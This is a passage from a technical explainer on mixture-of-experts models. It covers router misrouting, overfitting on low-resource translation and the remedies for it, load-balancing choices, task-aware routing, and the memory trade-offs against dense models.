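Learned routers can also choose poorly where the choice matters most. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, and measured the probability that the model gave to the solution's next token.

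They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternatives, which was above 90% for confident tokens and at most 50% for fragile ones.

| | Confident | In between | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's choice was the best set | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

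On confident tokens, almost any set of experts works. On fragile tokens, the router seems hardly better than chance at ranking the 33 sets compared. Its choice was among the ten best sets on 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly above the 30.3% expected by chance. Its choice was the best set on only 0.8% of them, compared with 3% for a random pick, but this understates the router's ability because the alternatives are random variations on its choice and are more likely to give extreme results, good or bad.

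The 20-point gap to the best set also overstates how much better a router could do, because the researchers identified that set using the correct next token, which a router doesn't know. They found gaps of 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens in three other models. Earlier research suggests that success in hard reasoning often depends on a few uncertain tokens, though these may not be the same as the fragile ones.

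Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the training signal. In these models, the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, and the gradient of the loss C for expert j's router score is:

g_j × ∇C · (E_j(x) − h) if the router chose expert j, and 0 otherwise

Here g_j is the expert's weight, E_j(x) is its output, h is the combined output of the chosen experts, and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training can adjust the relative weights of the chosen experts, but the prediction loss doesn't show whether an unchosen expert would have done better. Load balancing may bring in other experts, but it doesn't show which would improve the prediction.

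To test whether the router could choose better experts, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router, which holds about 0.001% of the model's weights. They trained it to prefer sets of experts that had given lower losses on difficult tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B both became slightly more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. At least some of the errors therefore came from the choice of experts rather than from what the experts had learned.

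The study did not compare tasks, but the missing signal could also prevent a router from separating them. If two tasks interfere in one expert, moving one task to another expert might help both. But the prediction loss can't show whether the move would help unless training sends some of that task's tokens to the other expert.

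## When does expert routing fail to help, or do harm?

Expert routing fails most clearly on tasks with little training data, because the extra weights let a model memorize a small dataset more easily. In translation experiments, expert routing made translation quality worse for rare languages until researchers added safeguards against memorization. Even then, quality for these languages was often only about as good as in a dense model. Routing can also reduce how much small tasks benefit from related ones, and the experts take up a lot of memory.

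### Memorizing small datasets

Meta's researchers ran into this problem while developing NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes their preliminary experiments with 53 languages and 110 translation directions, each with 40,000 to 186 million training examples. They compared a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a sparse one that had 64 experts in every other feed-forward layer and used two of them per token.

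The table gives chrF++ scores, which measure overlap with human translations. Very-low-resource languages have fewer than 100,000 publicly available sentence pairs. The last row shows scores with an added remedy, described below.

| Model | Out of English, all | Out of English, very low | Into English, all | Into English, very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 43.3 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 experts | 43.3 | 29.7 | 52.9 | 43.7 |
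| Dense, with dropout | 43.7 | 33.1 | 54.4 | 47.9 |
| 64 experts, with dropout | 44.3 | 32.5 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| 64 experts, with dropout and expert masking | 44.7 | 33.4 | 54.8 | 48.3 |

Without dropout, adding experts lowered translation scores for very-low-resource languages by 1.9 points out of English and 2.8 points into English, while scores for high-resource languages rose slightly. All the models trained for 100,000 steps. High-resource languages need training that long, but it gives the model time to memorize the training data for low-resource ones. The sparse model overfitted far more than the dense one on English-to-Kongo translation, while neither overfitted on English-to-French.

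Experts did better in a smaller pair of models, built around a dense model of 615 million parameters. With dropout, they raised scores for very-low-resource languages by 0.9 and 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that experts had less to add to the larger dense model because it already had enough capacity for high-resource languages, and that the risk of overfitting on low-resource languages grew.

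Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale (2022), in *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested several remedies on the larger model:

- **Expert output masking** ignores the outputs of randomly chosen experts during training. It raised very-low-resource scores by 0.9 points out of English and 0.6 into English, compared with dropout alone.
- **Final output masking** ignores the whole expert layer's output for some tokens. The gains were 0.6 and 1.1 points.
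- **Conditional routing** adds an ordinary feed-forward network beside the experts and learns how much weight to give each. With one expert per token, to keep computation equal, the gains were 0.7 and 1.0 points.
- **A curriculum** starts with the languages that can train for longest and adds the others later. The gains were 0.8 and 0.2 points.

The curriculum worked only when it was timed by when each language pair had started to overfit in an earlier run. Grouping pairs by amount of data lowered most scores. Combining the better curriculum with expert output masking gave slightly worse results than masking alone.

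These gains mostly repair damage that the experts had caused. The best of these remedies beat the dense model with dropout by only 0.3 points on very-low-resource translation from English and 0.9 points on translation into English. The dense model had no masking, although final output masking works in dense models too.

Conditional routing with two experts per token did much better when translating from English, scoring 35.7, but it required 23% more computation than the baseline. *No Language Left Behind* reports only 33.4 for a similar model with a different dropout rate, so the larger gain may not be reliable.

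The remedies also helped at full scale. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) reports that the curriculum and expert masking together raised the average score from 44.8 to 45.4 out of English and from 56.2 to 57.2 into English. Very-low-resource scores rose by 2.2 points out of English and 3.9 into English, while high-resource scores fell by 1.4 and 2.6. However, the published averages imply that high-resource languages make up about 26% of languages in the baseline results but a third in the final ones. The two sets of results may therefore group languages differently, which would distort the changes by resource level.

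Language models show the same weakness when their training text is repeated. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with equal active parameters on the same total number of tokens, but varied how often the text repeated. The smallest dense models could be trained on the same text 8 times with little harm, while the performance of sparse ones began to decline at 4. Sparse models remained better than dense ones up to 16 passes but were worse at 32. The damage depended on the number of stored parameters, not active ones.

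This matters for multitask training because developers often repeat small datasets to balance the mixture. In the earlier sampling example, a temperature of 5 meant training on the small language's data 29 times. Gupta and colleagues found that sampling all GLUE tasks equally, instead of in proportion to their size, lowered their expert model's average score on the four smallest tasks from 82.7 to 80.6.

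Training on related text may offer some protection against the harm from repeated data. When Jha and colleagues mixed fresh web text with repeated scientific papers, the web text reduced that harm. It did not help with repeated computer code, which is less like web text.

Strong dropout or masking let sparse models outperform dense ones even after 64 passes over the same data, though not as well as with entirely fresh text. But strong dropout lowered performance when the data repeated little. A single dropout setting for the whole model can therefore help small tasks while hurting large ones.

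### Too many experts for the data

Adding experts can stop helping even when a model learns only one task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MoEC*, trained English-to-German translation models on about 4 million sentence pairs. The BLEU score was 27.1 for a dense model and varied as follows with the number of experts:

| Experts | Ordinary routing | Clustered routing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.49 | 30.50 |
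| 32 | 30.81 | 30.84 |
| 64 | 30.59 | 32.50 |
| 128 | 30.21 | 32.40 |

Ordinary routing did best with 32 experts. The model with 64 had a higher training loss, so memorization can't be the only problem. Xie and colleagues point out that adding experts gives each one fewer and less varied tokens, so it may not learn enough.

The proposed remedy groups the experts into clusters. An added loss pushes experts in the same cluster toward similar routing probabilities, so they learn from similar tokens. Training also makes a random half of each cluster's experts unavailable to the router, so the router sends tokens to other experts in the cluster.

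Too much sharing removed the benefit. Without the random hiding, a model with 64 experts scored 32.16 with clusters of four and 32.21 with clusters of eight, but 29.98 with clusters of sixteen, which is worse than using no clusters.

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned 64-expert models on individual GLUE tasks. With ordinary experts, the models scored 86.3 on MRPC and 88.3 on STS-B, below a dense model's 87.5 and 89.2, but they beat the dense model on the four largest tasks. With clustered routing, they scored at least as well as the dense model on STS-B and slightly better on MRPC. Each model learned only one task, so the losses came from the expert design, not from interference between tasks.

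### Routing that settles too early

A router begins choosing experts before the model has learned much about its tasks, and those early choices may last. *Tricks for Training Sparse Translation Models* (Dua, Bhosale and colleagues, 2022) studied BASE layers, which treat routing as an assignment problem and give every expert an equal load. It found that languages' use of experts changed little after the first 10,000 training steps. A low-resource language could then remain tied to experts that learned little from high-resource languages.

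Their first remedy, temperature heating, raises the sampling temperature gradually instead of fixing it:

T_e = T_s × √(1 + k × e ÷ C)

T_s is the starting temperature, e is the number of completed passes over the data, C is the maximum number of passes, and k controls how fast the temperature rises. With k = 1, a starting temperature of 1.5 rises to about 2.1. High-resource languages dominate early training and spread over the experts. Low-resource languages become more common later, when they can use experts that have already learned something useful.

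The second remedy is to train a dense model first. Dua and colleagues then add a router and separately train the copies of each feed-forward layer on different processors. All the experts therefore start with weights trained on every language.

These are the BLEU scores for translation from English in a collection of 50 languages. Training time is how long each model took to reach the same prediction error.

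| Model | High-resource | Medium | Low-resource | All | Training time (thousands of minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24.7 | 23.7 | 10.7 | 22.5 | 596 |
| Dense, with heating | 25.9 | 23.4 | 10.5 | 22.7 | 173 |
| BASE layers | 26.6 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 221 |
| BASE layers, with heating | 26.5 | 23.0 | 9.3 | 22.4 | 151 |
| Dense training, then BASE layers | 26.8 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 122 |
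| Dense training, then BASE layers, with heating | 26.7 | 23.1 | 9.8 | 22.7 | 87 |

Without the remedies, BASE layers scored 2 points below the dense model on low-resource languages. The two remedies together recovered about half of that loss. The resulting model matched the average score of a dense model with heating and took half as long to train. In a separate test, heating from a starting temperature of 2 brought the low-resource score to 10.1, still below the dense model's.

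On a smaller collection of 15 languages, dense training raised the BASE model's average score from 19.5 to 20.2 but took 12% longer. Adding heating gave almost the same score and cut the total time by about 60% compared with the original BASE model. The advantage over a dense model is uncertain, because the paper lists the dense model's average as 19.8 in one comparison and 19.4 in another.

Routing also stabilized early in Jha and colleagues' newer models. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of test tokens had the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and the share exceeded 95% by the end. But stable routing may not be the main cause of overfitting. Dropout greatly reduced overfitting without a matching change in routing stability, so Jha and colleagues suspect that what the experts learn matters more.

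### Losing help from related tasks

Keeping tasks apart also prevents them from helping each other. Elbayad and colleagues' conditional routing provides a test of this, because a setting called the budget controls the balance between the experts and the shared feed-forward network. At a budget of 0, everything goes through the shared network, and at 1 the model can always use the experts. These are the scores with one expert per token:

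| Budget for experts | Out of English, all | Out of English, very low | Into English, all | Into English, very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43.8 | 32.7 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.4 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 54.9 | 48.6 |
| 0.6 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| 0.8 | 44.6 | 33.5 | 54.3 | 47.7 |

Translation out of English improved steadily as the experts' share grew, but translation into English did best with more sharing. In that direction, scores for very-low-resource languages fell by a full point when the budget rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Languages translated into English share an output language, so they may have more to learn from one another. But a larger budget gives the model more capacity to memorize the training data for rare languages, so lost transfer may not explain the whole drop.

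On GLUE, training a separate model for each task hurts small tasks that are closely related to larger ones. Gupta and colleagues compared separate BERT-base models with a joint expert model that used task-aware gating. The separate models scored 9.7 points lower on RTE, 5.9 lower on MRPC and 1.3 lower on STS-B. Scores on the other five tasks differed by at most 0.2 points. CoLA and SST-2, which have no closely related tasks in GLUE, did no worse with separate models.

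The best degree of separation therefore differs between tasks in the same model, and no single setting suits them all.

### Even use against specialization

Load balancing can force unrelated tasks into the same expert when their datasets differ in size. Suppose four experts must each process 25% of the tokens, and one task supplies only 10%. Even if one expert processes all of that task's tokens, 60% of the expert's tokens must come from other tasks, related or not.

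The span over which the model balances its experts also matters. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that early expert models applied the balancing term within each micro-batch, the small group of examples that a processor handles at once. Those examples often come from one domain, such as code, so the term spreads that domain over all the experts. Newer models relax this in two ways:

- **Balancing over the whole batch.** Qwen3 counts tokens over all the micro-batches in a training step. Code can then use some experts and ordinary prose others, provided that the total is even.
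- **Adjusting the choice directly.** DeepSeek-V3 adds a small bias to each expert's router score before choosing. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how training lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. This leaves out the balancing loss, whose gradient can conflict with the gradient of the main task.

*Demons in the Detail* (2025) finds that balancing over the whole batch significantly improves performance, and attributes this to the greater variety of domains in each count. It notes that DeepSeek-V3's developers got similar results from whole-batch balancing and from the bias method. Balancing over the whole batch may therefore matter more than removing the balancing loss.

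Neither method removes the problem of unequal tasks, because both still aim to use the experts evenly overall. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) shows in a simple setting why that aim can be wrong. The researchers trained models with 16 experts on artificial data from mixtures with fewer effective components. Without a balancing penalty, the models effectively used 6.09 experts for an even mixture and 3.82 for an uneven one, almost exactly matching the number of effective components in each. Encouraging even use of all 16 could make training succeed less often, even when the true components were equally common.

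However, balance and specialization can be compatible. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a model can divide tokens equally among experts that learn very different things. But the proof allows any grouping of tokens, so the equal groups need not match the boundaries between tasks, and in the example above they cannot.

Some models may not need a balancing loss. Gupta and colleagues left it out because early trials of it and other additions lowered performance, and they did not find a few experts dominating. They suggest that training on several tasks may itself have led the experts to divide the work. Their model had only four experts per layer, so this may not hold for models with hundreds.

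### New and unlabeled tasks

Routing by task label works well in translation, because the user has to name the target language anyway. It is less suitable for an assistant that receives any kind of request, because someone or something must first identify the task. Task-aware gating also needs a router for each new task.

Gupta and colleagues tested several choices of router when they fine-tuned their GLUE model on about 2,400 examples from SciTail, the collection of science inference questions:

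| Model and router | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, trained on SciTail alone | 90.6 |
| Dense, after joint GLUE training | 93.3 |
| Experts, new random router | 91.2 |
| Experts, SST-2 router | 91.8 |
| Experts, RTE router | 92.6 |
| Experts, MNLI router | 92.9 |
| Experts, one router for all tasks | 92.9 |

With a random router, the expert model scored only 0.6 points higher than a model that had not been trained on GLUE, so it lost most of the benefit of joint training. The MNLI router avoided most of that loss, but choosing it required knowing that SciTail is an inference task.

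The model with one router for all tasks did just as well and did not require choosing a router. It did worse only with 235 examples, where it scored 89.3 and the MNLI router scored 90.0. The dense joint model did not require choosing a router either.

### Memory, larger dense models and separate models

A sparse model saves computation but has to keep every expert in memory unless it routes by task. Dag and colleagues' largest model has 21.23 billion parameters, which need about 42 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would need 2.3 gigabytes.

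When memory is limited, the best number of experts depends on how much computation is available for training. Dag and colleagues' 16-expert and 4-expert models, compared earlier, take up nearly equal storage, but the 4-expert model has twice as many active parameters. The 16-expert model was better with little training computation, and the 4-expert model was better with more. The switch came at 1.7 × 10^18 operations with 12 languages and 2.75 × 10^18 with 200, so the 16-expert model remained the better use of memory for longer when there were more languages to learn.

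The NLLB experiments show how strong a larger dense model can be. All of these models use dropout, and the last also uses expert masking:

| Translation | Dense, 615 million | 64 experts, based on 615 million | Dense, 1.3 billion | 64 experts, based on 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 41.9 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 44.7 |
| Into English | 51.8 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| Between other languages | 39.6 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
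| Out of English, very low | 31.1 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Into English, very low | 45.3 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 48.3 |

Doubling the dense model's size helped at least as much as adding 64 experts to the smaller one, and clearly more for very-low-resource languages. The larger dense model requires more computation per token than the smaller model with experts, but stores far fewer weights. Adding experts to the larger model improved the three overall averages by another 0.4 to 1.0 points but, judging by its layer sizes, the resulting model stores about 27 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the dense one. The extra storage may be worthwhile for a service with heavy traffic, where computation is the main expense, but not for someone with a single small processor.

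Separate models are a serious alternative to expert routing when there are only a few tasks. Gupta and colleagues' expert version of BERT-large stores 940 million parameters, compared with 345 million for the dense model. Two dense copies, one per task, would store 690 million and could not interfere with each other. They would be the simpler choice for two tasks that, unlike RTE and MNLI, benefit little from being trained together.

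Gupta and colleagues obtained their scores by fine-tuning a separate copy of the expert model on each of eight tasks. Keeping all eight copies would mean storing 7.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 billion for eight separate dense models. A single expert model shared by all eight tasks would need about a third of the dense models' storage, but the reported scores don't come from such a model.
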